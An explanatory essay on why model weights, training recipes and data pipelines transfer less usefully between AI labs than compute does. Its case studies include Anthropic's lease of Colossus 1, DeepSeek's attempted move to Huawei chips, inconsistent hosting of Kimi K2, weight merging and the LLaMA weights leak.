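# Why model weights, training recipes and data pipelines are harder to move between AI labs than computing power

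## What an AI lab owns, and what it means to transfer it

A frontier lab is a company that can build AI models close to the best in existence at a given time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It owns or rents a lot of compute, meaning the chips, power and data centres that train and run its models. It also owns intangible assets, which include the models, the methods that produced them, the systems that supply training data, and what its staff know. Some of these assets change hands, some more easily than others, when one lab licenses another's technology, hires its researchers or steals its files, or when a government orders a company to share.

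In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay prompted by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, the blogger jhallard discusses what a government could take from one lab and hand to another. Jhallard reports having done technical work for a few years at a frontier lab, without saying which. The essay grants that datasets, weights and training routines can move faster than steel, but argues that "digital capital is path-dependent and leaky". A rival lab would know at once how to use new chips, but might struggle to fit in an improvement designed around another lab's architecture. Much of the most valuable know-how is also tacit knowledge, which "by definition, can't be seized and transferred".

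This is an insider's judgement, and the essay includes no measurements to support it. The essay also doesn't claim that chips are effortless to transfer. New orders take months or years to arrive, and an existing data centre can change users within weeks only if the receiving lab can get it working. Chips are slow to deliver but easy to absorb, whereas weights, recipes and pipelines arrive at once but may then prove less useful than expected.

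### From raw text to a running model

Making a model starts with data. Staff gather web pages, books and computer code, remove duplicates and junk, use other models to write additional examples, and decide how much of each kind to include. The system that does all this is the data pipeline. A lab that copied only a finished dataset would still need a pipeline to produce the next one.

Pre-training comes next. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the actual next token had probability *p*, the loss on that token is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* gets smaller. An algorithm called the optimiser then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Those numbers are the model weights, and together with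 the matching code they are enough to run the model.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but is a poor assistant. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Much of this is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts and a program or a person scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training gives the lab new weights, as well as practice tasks, scoring programs and instructions for human raters.

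The training recipe covers both stages. It is the full set of choices a lab makes in training a model: the architecture, the optimiser, the schedule, the order of stages, the design of rewards, and the fixes for whatever went wrong. Some of it is recorded in code. Outsiders can't easily tell how much isn't, but jhallard describes settings picked on a hunch, experiments that work very well for reasons nobody can explain, and big runs launched in the hope that a trend across several smaller ones will hold.

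The last component is the inference stack, the software and settings that run a trained model for users. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the radiology company Harrison.ai, describes a model whose custom architecture required engineers to write their own extension to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They also added in-house methods that keep the model's answers close to what is in the scan, and a further layer that consults several models on one task. The company's evaluations cover this whole system. Someone who copied only the weights would have its central part but would need to do more work to run it.

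### Six assets

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to list such components and what each would let an outsider do. Its entry for trained weights begins "Alone, nothing". With the architecture as well, anyone can run the model or fine-tune it (train it a little further for some purpose) with very little computing power. Well-chosen hyperparameters, the settings that designers fix before training starts, let an outsider skip an expensive search. The data-processing code lets an outsider reproduce the pipeline. The list also includes tacit knowledge, described as "often very helpful (and sometimes necessary)" for training advanced models.

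They were writing about the danger of releasing models to the public, so they had little reason to consider what the original owner loses. In a transfer between competitors, that loss matters a good deal, and so does what the receiver must already have.

| Asset | Can a rival copy it? | Does the owner lose it when a rival gains it? | What else does the rival need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | No. The rival needs the physical machines, or access to them | Yes, for as long as the rival uses them | Power, cooling, networking, engineers, and a model worth training |
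| Model weights | Yes, exactly | No, though the owner loses exclusivity | Architecture code, tokenizer, inference stack, chips |
| Training recipe | The written part | No, though the owner may lose a lead | Compute, suitable data, compatible code, people who know the reasons behind the choices |
| Data pipeline | The code and stored data, but not the supplier contracts or the flow of user data | No, unless suppliers or users leave too | Sources of new data, compute for filtering and generation, a sense of what good data looks like |
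| Evaluation tools | Yes | No, though a test loses value once its answers spread into training data | Judgement about which scores predict real usefulness |
| People | No | Yes, apart from what they wrote down or taught colleagues | Compute, data, tools, and often their former colleagues |

Compute and people can serve only one lab at a time. Everything between them in the table can be copied, so a thief or a licensee can have it while the owner keeps it. This is also why the number of files that changed hands is a poor measure of how much capability went with them.

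An asset is path-dependent when its value depends on earlier choices made by the lab that built it, such as its chips, code, tokenizer and base model. For example, a language model stores one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the owner's tokenizer determines which piece of text each row represents. If another lab runs the weights with its own tokenizer, the output is gibberish. Copying the tokenizer file along with the weights solves this problem, but other dependencies are harder to deal with. Some labs build dense models, which use every weight to process every token, while others build mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. A method for balancing the load among sub-networks has no use in a dense model. jhallard argues that a choice like this shapes a lab's infrastructure, its expertise and even what it can attempt a year later.

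Leakage is the spread of an asset or idea beyond its intended holders, which lowers the value of holding it exclusively. It happens when researchers change employers, papers describe methods, or outsiders train their own models on a released model's answers. The essay treats "path-dependent" and "leaky" as parts of one difficulty, but the two properties conflict. Path dependence makes a copy worth less to the receiver than the original was to the owner, while leakage does damage only because copies are worth something to receivers. Both can be true of one lab if they apply to different things. A general idea, such as rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics problems, may spread in weeks, while the many adjustments that made it work on one lab's systems remain at that lab. If even the adjustments leak, or matter little, the claim that these assets are hard to move becomes doubtful.

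### Written and unwritten knowledge

Codified knowledge is know-how that somebody has put into documents, code or data, so others can copy it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people or teams use but have not written down, and sometimes cannot. The term goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical article, quotes his example of a familiar face, which we can pick out among a million, usually without being able to say how. Writing for physicists, Polanyi explained that we rely on the particulars while attending to the whole they contribute to, and can report with confidence only what we attend to. An engineer who glances at the graph of a training run and says that it is about to fail may likewise be unable to say which details led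 to that judgment.

"Tacit" covers several conditions that call for different remedies. The sociologist Harry Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separated three.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but have not, perhaps because they want to keep it secret or don't realise that the other person lacks it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins calls it tacit "for no deep reason". In a lab, it would include the list of things that people tried and dropped, or the reason for an odd threshold in a data filter. Seger and colleagues give know-how about the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, as an example of tacit knowledge in AI. That know-how is relational too, because the 2022 paper they point to summarises it in a form anyone can read.

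Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person can do but cannot put into words, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins was writing about the body, and little in AI research depends on the body, so the trained eye in Polanyi's example is a closer parallel. This kind of knowledge is less secure than it looks, because a machine can take over a skill that the person who has it could never explain. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle, and Collins remarked that a robot with fast enough reactions might ride by following it, although no human could.

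Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a newcomer gets it by living among the members. Collins's standard case is a whole society and the rules of its language. Applying the idea to a research team stretches it, because a team is far smaller, but others have extended it in this direction. Edgar Whitley of the London School of Economics, reviewing Collins, concluded that a firm hoping to profit from another firm's ideas needs long-term access to that firm's people as well as its plans. jhallard similarly holds that a particular grouping of researchers, leaders and resources separates a top team from an expensive collection of talent.

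Knowledge of how to build a model is probably spread across a team, because the work is divided among specialists. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 contributors to a model that the South Korean government supported: 18 in model engineering, 20 in data engineering, two in computing infrastructure and three in business and compliance. Five had changed affiliation since doing the work. Anyone who hired one of those five gained part of what the group knew, but the list doesn't show how valuable that part was or whether the group was worse off without it.

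If know-how is mostly relational, the receiver needs time and someone willing to answer questions, which a determined buyer can arrange. Mostly collective know-how is harder to move, because the receiver has to bring over the team or build a new one. Collins warns that the kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who lacks them. The receiver therefore cannot tell from a failed attempt at copying what was missing. In Collins's study of physicists copying a laser, much of the missing knowledge was relational.

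A lab's systems can also depend on features that nobody knows are important. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that some of what Collins counts as tacit knowledge was only a feature that builders reproduced by copying a working design, without knowing that it mattered. AI labs have many such features, if jhallard's account of inexplicable successes is right. An exact copy transfers them intact, but they cause trouble later when the receiving lab changes something without knowing what the old arrangement protected.

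It is uncertain how long any of this will remain in people's heads. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI systems help build their successors. The skill of an AI system that does research lies in its weights, instructions and logs, all of which are files. jhallard concedes that automation could reduce the dependence on particular people that the rest of the essay assumes, but leaves open whether it will reach the core researchers.

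### Four meanings of "transfer"

People use "transferred" to describe several different outcomes. *Holding* a copy, the weakest sense, means having the files on the receiver's disks. *Running* the model means getting it to answer users about as well and as cheaply as it did for its owner, which takes the matching code, an inference stack and chips. *Improving* it means making it better at things its owner had not already taught it. *Building its successor* means training a next model that is competitive when it appears, which requires nearly everything in the table at once.

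A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can carry in under fifteen minutes. Copying weights is easier than moving chips, and running them takes ordinary engineering if the model has a common architecture. The claim that weights are harder to move than computing power would be false if moving them meant only holding and running a copy.

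So the test of a transfer has to be whether the receiver can improve the model and build its successor. Improvement has to mean more than changing a model's tone or teaching it a company's vocabulary, since almost anyone with the weights can already do that through cheap fine-tuning. The receiver must be able to raise the model's general ability, which requires good tasks, reliable scoring and a sense of what the model can withstand. Building a successor is harder still, partly because other labs keep advancing. jhallard describes positions at the top of the rankings changing within weeks, so a lab that faithfully rebuilds last year's model has used a great deal of compute on something its rivals have already passed.

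Success at this last stage does not prove that transfer occurred. A latecomer that builds an excellent successor may have absorbed what it took from the owner, or it may have read the public papers, hired well and worked out the rest itself. But a lab that can succeed the second way has less need of anyone's secrets, so the owner's unwritten knowledge gives it less protection than the claim implies.

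## Computing power: Anthropic takes over xAI's Colossus 1

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that its competitor xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, had built to train Grok models. The landlord was SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had bought xAI in February. Ji recalls in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier in the year. Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would get more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, "within the month". Computing power should be the easiest frontier asset to hand over, so the deal is a useful benchmark for model weights, training recipes and data pipelines.

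Anthropic needed the chips urgently. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. New construction could not meet that demand in time. Anthropic's announcement also listed nearly one gigawatt due from Amazon by the end of 2026, and a five-gigawatt agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom that would begin to deliver only in 2027. Even Colossus 1, which was built unusually fast, took 122 days, according to *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025).

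### Whether the chips arrived on time

It is uncertain whether Anthropic had the whole site by the end of May. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry in a directory of data centres, gives 1 June as the start of Anthropic's use, but this assumes that the companies kept to the announcement. Epoch AI tracks the site largely through satellite images, which can show cooling equipment and power lines but not whose software is running. Anthropic's higher usage limits do not settle the question either, because Anthropic raised them on the day it announced the deal, before it could have had much use of the site, and also credited its other recent compute deals.

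The contract provided for a gradual start. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported, based on SpaceX's S-1 (the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public), that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while capacity ramped up. By then the deal also covered Colossus 2, the larger successor to Colossus 1. SpaceX's final prospectus, in June, described about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites, so some of the ramp-up may have been at Colossus 2.

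Later payments are better evidence that the capacity did arrive. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied about $5.03 billion of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. That is roughly $1.68 billion a month, well above the price agreed in June, so the customer was presumably receiving at least the capacity SpaceX had promised then. The handover therefore took at most a few months, and possibly less than four weeks, which is quick for a $12.9 billion facility.

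The arrangement has since grown. In its S-1, filed in October, Anthropic put its commitment to SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything, which Anthropic expected it to do in December. In November, Musk said Anthropic might want another ten gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). That is about thirty times the capacity of the original site.

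### Why a rival could use the site so soon

Anthropic already trained and ran its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so it had working software for the GPUs in Memphis before it signed the lease. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is the same in every Nvidia data centre, and most AI software runs on it. The lease also covered the equipment around the GPUs. *SpaceX*, by robonomics, quotes the revised S-1, which lists processors, storage and high-speed networking. Anthropic had to bring its weights and its inference stack, which it already had.

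The deal avoided much of what makes other transfers difficult, because neither lab had to learn how the other trains models. Anthropic had no use for Grok's weights or the reasons behind xAI's choices, and SpaceX could host Claude without knowing how Anthropic made it. Running a data centre also takes unwritten knowledge, such as which racks run hot or which cables fail. But that knowledge didn't have to move, because the contracts were for cloud services, and the owner normally keeps operating the building under such contracts.

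SpaceX has also sold computing capacity to Google and to Reflection AI, a younger lab that agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". It had a motive to say so, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic and so need not file the contracts. But its later business supports the claim. By November it was earning more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

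The lease did not test whether a rival could train a frontier model at Colossus 1. Tom Brown, who runs compute at Anthropic, wrote in May that the company would use the site for inference, meaning running finished models for users (*Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute*, 2026). The lease could still help with training, because a lab that serves its users from one site can free chips for training at another. But inference is easier than training, and Colossus 1 was better suited to it.

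### The mixed-chip problem

xAI filled the building with whatever Nvidia could supply at the time. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) lists three types: the H100, the H200 and the newer GB200. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, drawing on a report by the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, gives roughly 150,000, 50,000 and 20,000 of each, and argues that the mixture made the site a poor place to train Grok.

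In the usual way of training a large model, every chip computes its share of a step, and then all the chips exchange results before the next step begins. If chip *i* needs time *t*ᵢ, the step takes max(*t*ᵢ), the time of the slowest chip, and the faster chips sit idle until it finishes. Engineers call this the straggler effect. Inference does not have this constraint across a site, because a small group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model and answer requests by itself. A group of older chips answers fewer requests but does not slow the other groups.

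Tom's Hardware connects this effect to xAI reportedly getting only 11% of the theoretical computing power out of its GPUs, against 40% or more at Meta and Google. Mixing older and newer chips cannot alone explain a gap that large. Epoch AI counts the site's 200,000 older chips as equal to 200,000 H100s and its 30,000 newer ones as equal to another 76,000, for a total of 276,000. If every newer chip slowed to the pace of an H100, the site would still do the work of 230,000 H100s, or 83% of its potential. A lab that normally got 40% of the theoretical computing power would drop to about 33%. xAI could also have avoided the slowdown by training on the older chips and using the newer ones for something else.

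So other causes must have contributed. Axios, which credits the 11% figure to The Information and applies it to all the company's chips, says it is unclear how much of it reflects weak demand. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told Axios that Grok's user base had never grown large enough to use Colossus 1's full capacity. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting, which adds ageing network equipment and communication delays between the Memphis site and two other campuses more than ten miles away. A tenant that only wants to answer users' requests has little reason to join the three campuses into one machine.

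"Poor for training" is also a relative judgement. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues called Colossus 1 the largest single coherent cluster in full operation, leaving aside Google's practice of training across several sites. Musk explained the lease by saying that the company "had already moved training to Colossus 2" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*), which implies that it had been training at Colossus 1 until then. The S-1 text that Willison (2026) reproduced two weeks later places the training of Grok 5 at Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates in *Colossus 2* that the site uses only B200 and B300 chips, both from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

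xAI had therefore given up its second-best site, and it did so when a better one was ready. A lab with a single data centre would have found the deal far more costly. Even so, the hardware was probably worth more to the receiver than to its owner, which is the reverse of what jhallard expects for weights and recipes. The value of Colossus 1 depended on what each lab wanted to do with it, and Anthropic happened to want what the site did well.

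### A lease can end

After the announcement, Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison remarked that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. The ordinary exit clause may matter more, because SpaceX could use it without accusing Anthropic of harm. Under the June terms, either company could give 90 days' notice of termination after the first three months. The October terms moved the earliest notice to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, so SpaceX could have the first block of capacity back by early April 2027. SpaceX disclosed in its S-1 that it might want the chips for its own projects.

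*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX can end before the replacement capacity arrives. Anthropic's amended filing lists $213.8 billion of arrangements that either side might terminate or that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals. The company expects only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027.

Compute is easy to transfer in both directions, which is a disadvantage for a tenant. A landlord, or a government that reallocates a data centre, can take away all of the tenant's use of the machines, whereas nobody can recall copied weights.

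### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

Anthropic's software already ran on Nvidia hardware, which Colossus 1 uses. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, tried the harder task of switching to another company's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train the successor to its R1 reasoning model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. According to the newspaper's sources, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on Ascend, even with help from a team of Huawei engineers. It went back to Nvidia for training, kept Huawei's chips for inference, and missed a launch planned for May. The sources blamed unstable hardware, slower links between chips and weaker software.

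DeepSeek's earlier engineering probably made the move harder. It had written the training code for V3, the base model for R1, to suit one Nvidia chip, the H800. The code did much of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which the Ascend chips of the time did not support natively, and set aside part of each processor to move data between machines. These optimisations helped DeepSeek train cheaply, but they had to be redone for a different chip. Ascend chips could still train large models. In May 2025 Huawei's own researchers described training a model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 of them. They had chosen the model's dimensions to suit the hardware, much as Microsoft later fitted an architecture to its own cluster.

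Inference moved to Huawei's Ascend chips sooner. When DeepSeek released an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, at the end of September 2025, Huawei released code to run it on Ascend the same day. DeepSeek also published parts of the model's software in TileLang, a programming language less closely tied to Nvidia than CUDA. In April 2026 Huawei also announced support for DeepSeek's next flagship, V4. DeepSeek thus took about eight months after R1 to get same-day support for a new model, and about fifteen to get it for a flagship. Neither release shows that DeepSeek had moved the full training of a flagship to Ascend.

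Labs can use more than one family of chips, despite DeepSeek's difficulty. Anthropic uses three, which gives it more suppliers to choose from, but a lab must first write and test separate low-level code for each family and learn how each one fails. Compute within a family is close to interchangeable, especially for inference, and a new site mostly adds more of what the lab already has. A lab that switches to a new family may spend a year or more adapting its software, even with the supplier's engineers on site, with no assurance that training will work.

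## Model weights: the same files in other hands

A file of model weights takes up very little room. A link that carries *R* bits per second moves *N* weights of *b* bytes each in 8*Nb*/*R* seconds, because a byte has eight bits. At ten gigabits per second, a trillion one-byte weights take 800 seconds, or just over 13 minutes. At two bytes per weight, the file is two terabytes and takes nearly 27 minutes.

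Some files are smaller still. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab that publishes the weights of its Kimi models, trained the trillion-weight Kimi K2 Thinking to work with four-bit weights. Willison (2025) points to a 658-gigabyte copy, which would cross the same link in under nine minutes, and notes that a developer ran the model on two Mac Studio desktop computers.

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory with armed guards and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of o3, the company's flagship reasoning model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to the wider internet. By the end of August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) had announced that o3 was running on a classified network for scientists at three nuclear weapons laboratories.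 This was about as easy as a transfer of weights can be, because Venado uses Nvidia chips, OpenAI cooperated, and the laboratory wanted a working model more than a better one.

### Different results from the same model

Companies that host Moonshot AI's models usually start with the published files and instructions, without staff sent by the lab. Their customers complained that Kimi K2 was unreliable at tool calls, the short pieces of structured text a model writes to make a program do something, such as search the web. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* is a public test of how well each host does.

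The test sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. Let *P* be the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and *R* the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The host's score for calling tools at the right moments is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The test also counts how many calls have the format the tool requires. A model's output is partly random, so even the responses from Moonshot's service vary between runs. Its repeated runs of the September 2025 version of K2 averaged 84%, and Moonshot accepts anything above 80%.

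These are some of the results for that version on 15 November 2025:

| Host | Tool calls made | Calls in valid format | Agreement on when to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |
| vLLM software, without a commercial host | 1,325 | 76.0% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | 80% or more |

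The hosts all started with the same release, but they may not have run identical weights, because some may have quantised them (stored them less precisely to save memory).

Quantisation was not the trouble in the one case that an engineer has described in detail. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, he recounts getting only 218 valid tool calls from K2 on his first attempt, against 1,286 from Moonshot's service. He found three faults, all of them outside the weights:

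- vLLM dropped a setting that adds a marker telling the model to begin its reply. Without the marker, the model often just continued the user's text. vLLM did this on purpose, as a security measure, because Moonshot's code had not declared the setting explicitly.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and Moonshot's template then printed the list into the prompt as though someone had typed it.
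- Kimi expects the identifiers of earlier tool calls to follow one pattern. Moonshot's service quietly renames any that do not, while vLLM passed them on unchanged. The model then imitated the odd identifiers, and vLLM could not read the result.

Corrections brought the number of valid calls to 1,007. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from producing the name of an unavailable tool, but vLLM had no equivalent. Five other hosts in the November results scored about 72% or 73% for valid format, so they probably lacked one too.

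Most of the missing knowledge was relational, in Collins's sense. Moonshot's engineers could explain it once somebody asked, and they put much of it into files that every host could download. They helped because Moonshot wanted outside hosts to succeed. A thief would not get that help, although he could still detect problems by comparing his copy with the owner's public service.

Hosts can correct some faults within days. When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis tested the model on the same mathematics competition across a range of hosts. Willison (2025) reported in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that the median score was 93.3% on most of them, 80% on Microsoft's Azure, and 36.7% on CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored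 the setting for reasoning effort. Five days after Willison's first report, Azure and Groq had both reached 93.3%, while Amazon's score had fallen from 83.3% to 80%.

It is harder to tell how fast Kimi's hosts improved, because Moonshot changed the scoring formula between rounds. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* summarises an earlier round in which AtlasCloud scored 48.93% for similarity to Moonshot's service. AtlasCloud passed the November check on when to call tools, which used the new formula.

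Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* blames many of the bad scores on users and hosts choosing the wrong settings for randomness. The broader test that Moonshot released with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 adds image questions, a full coding task, and long mathematics answers that expose memory bugs and damage from quantisation. Moonshot also began giving hosts models before release so that they could find faults before customers did. The company wrote that the knowledge to run open weights correctly must be open too.

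Outsiders can now run an open model about as well as its owner if they make the effort. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing commercial hosts with its own installations of three open models, which it built from the official weights and the labs' published instructions. DeepSeek's own service scored only slightly above Artificial Analysis's installation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and most other hosts scored about the same. The worst results for another model, GLM-5.2, came from hosts that cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, which has more to do with saving money than with a lack of know-how. Some old faults have lasted, however, and a year after the release of gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for Artificial Analysis's installation.

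Labs also make mistakes when running their own models. The blogger Chaudhary recalls a bug in which Anthropic sent short requests for Claude to servers set up for very long ones. The bug affected Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's services differently. Some of the variation between hosts therefore comes from the ordinary difficulty of running a large model.

### What a released file leaves out

Labs seldom publish the data, methods and training code that make a model easier to improve. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* gives up to six points for making a model available and up to twelve for disclosing these materials. A lab can therefore publish its weights under a permissive licence and still get only a third of the points.

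The optimiser state is the largest missing item, but it matters least. Adam, a standard optimiser, changes each weight in steps proportional to *m*/√*v*, where *m* is a running average of the weight's recent gradients (how the loss changes as the weight changes) and *v* is a running average of their squares. At four bytes per number, these averages add eight terabytes to a trillion-weight model. But each time Adam updates an average, it keeps a fraction β of the old value and takes 1 − β of the new one, so the average mostly reflects the last 1/(1 − β) steps. With common β settings of 0.9 for *m* and 0.95 for *v*, that is ten and twenty steps. A receiver can therefore start both averages at zero, take small steps at first, and rebuild them almost at once.

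The lack of intermediate checkpoints, the copies a lab saves during training, matters more. Labs usually shrink the optimiser's steps almost to zero by the end of pre-training, which lets the model settle. Teaching the finished model a lot of new material requires larger steps again, and these at first damage what it has already learned. Starting from a checkpoint saved before the reduction avoids much of this damage. Some releases don't even include the model from before post-training. OpenAI published gpt-oss only in its post-trained form, so outsiders who wanted to apply different post-training had to work against OpenAI's.

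One remedy depends on having the old training data. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) raised the step size, lowered it again, and mixed some of the old training text in with the new. Their models, of up to ten billion weights, did about as well as models trained from scratch on everything, and used much less compute. The researchers had the old text, but a receiver without the data mixture has to approximate it with public text and guess the proportions of code, mathematics and ordinary prose. If the guess is bad, the model may lose abilities that nobody thinks to check.

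The owner's evaluation tools would catch some of that damage, but the receiver usually lacks those too. K2's hosts had little to compare their results with until Moonshot published its test. Receivers also lack the reward models that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which is most limiting where quality is a matter of taste. A receiver can test code by running it, but to improve essays or medical advice it has to pay people to judge them or find another model whose judgement is good enough.

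Fine-tuners have done well in the easier case. In July 2025 the Agentica project and the company Together AI trained the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning on about 4,500 public software tasks, using 64 Nvidia H100s for six days. The resulting model, DeepSWE, solved 42% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, then a leading test of coding ability, up from 23% before the training. The team had none of Alibaba's optimiser state, training data or reward models.

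Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, went much further with Kimi K2.5. It continued the pre-training, applied large-scale RL, and released the result in March 2026 as Composer 2. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor evidently managed to improve the model without the missing files, but it had its own substitutes for them, including a coding test built from real work sessions, and it used several times as much compute on Kimi as Moonshot had. Both successes were in coding, where work is easy to grade, so they are weaker evidence that a receiver could improve a model's abilities in general.

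### Why two labs' weights cannot simply be averaged

A lab that obtained a rival's weights would like to combine them with its own. Averaging the two files number by number, the obvious method, almost never works, even if the two models do exactly the same thing.

Lab A trains a tiny network with one input *x* and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies *x* by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. Training gives the neurons weights of 1 and −1, so the network computes the absolute value of *x*. For *x* = 3, the neurons output 3 and 0, and for *x* = −3, they output 0 and 3, so the total is 3 in both cases.

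Lab B's training happens to give the neurons weights of −1 and 1. The neurons have swapped weights, but the sum of their outputs is the same for every *x*, so the two networks are equally good. Averaging the networks makes both weights 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

The *n* neurons in a layer can be arranged in *n*! orders that all compute the same function, and nothing makes independent training runs arrive at the same order. Researchers can sometimes correct for this. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reordered one network's neurons to match another's as closely as possible before averaging the two sets of weights. This worked almost perfectly for some very wide image-recognition networks, and less well for narrower ones.

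Two labs' language models usually differ in structure as well as in the order of their weights. Moonshot based Kimi K2's architecture closely on DeepSeek-V3's, yet K2 has 384 sub-networks in each mixture-of-experts layer where V3 has 256, half as many attention heads, and a different vocabulary. Many of the two models' weight tables are therefore different sizes and can't be paired up. A lab that has both sets of weights must choose one to build on, though it can still train that model on the other's answers.

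Merging works well when the models share a starting point. Suppose two teams start with Lab A's weights of 1 and −1. One team's fine-tuning changes them to 1.2 and −1, and the other's to 1 and −0.8. Averaging the two sets gives 1.1 and −0.9, and for any *x* the merged network's output is exactly halfway between those of the two fine-tuned ones. Averaging each neuron with its counterpart makes sense because both still have the same role. Real networks are more complicated, but fine-tuning usually changes the weights little enough for the same reasoning to hold.

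Labs now routinely merge models within their own families. Cohere's 2025 technical report on Command A, a model with 111 billion weights, describes how separate teams trained specialist models in areas such as code, mathematics and safety from the same parent model and then merged them. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), ByteDance researchers averaged checkpoints from a single training run and got a better model than the individual checkpoints. The largest models they tested had more than 100 billion weights.

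A receiver can therefore merge its own fine-tuned versions of the weights it took, or versions that other people have made from the same release. But it cannot merge in its earlier models, so whatever it spent on them does not carry over. This is a strong form of path dependence, because two labs may both have excellent weights and still be unable to merge them.

### Leaks, and how quickly a copy ages

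Meta announced its first LLaMA models in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but within days hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. By the middle of March, a Stanford team with legitimate access had fine-tuned one of the models into a passable chatbot, Alpaca, for under $600. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

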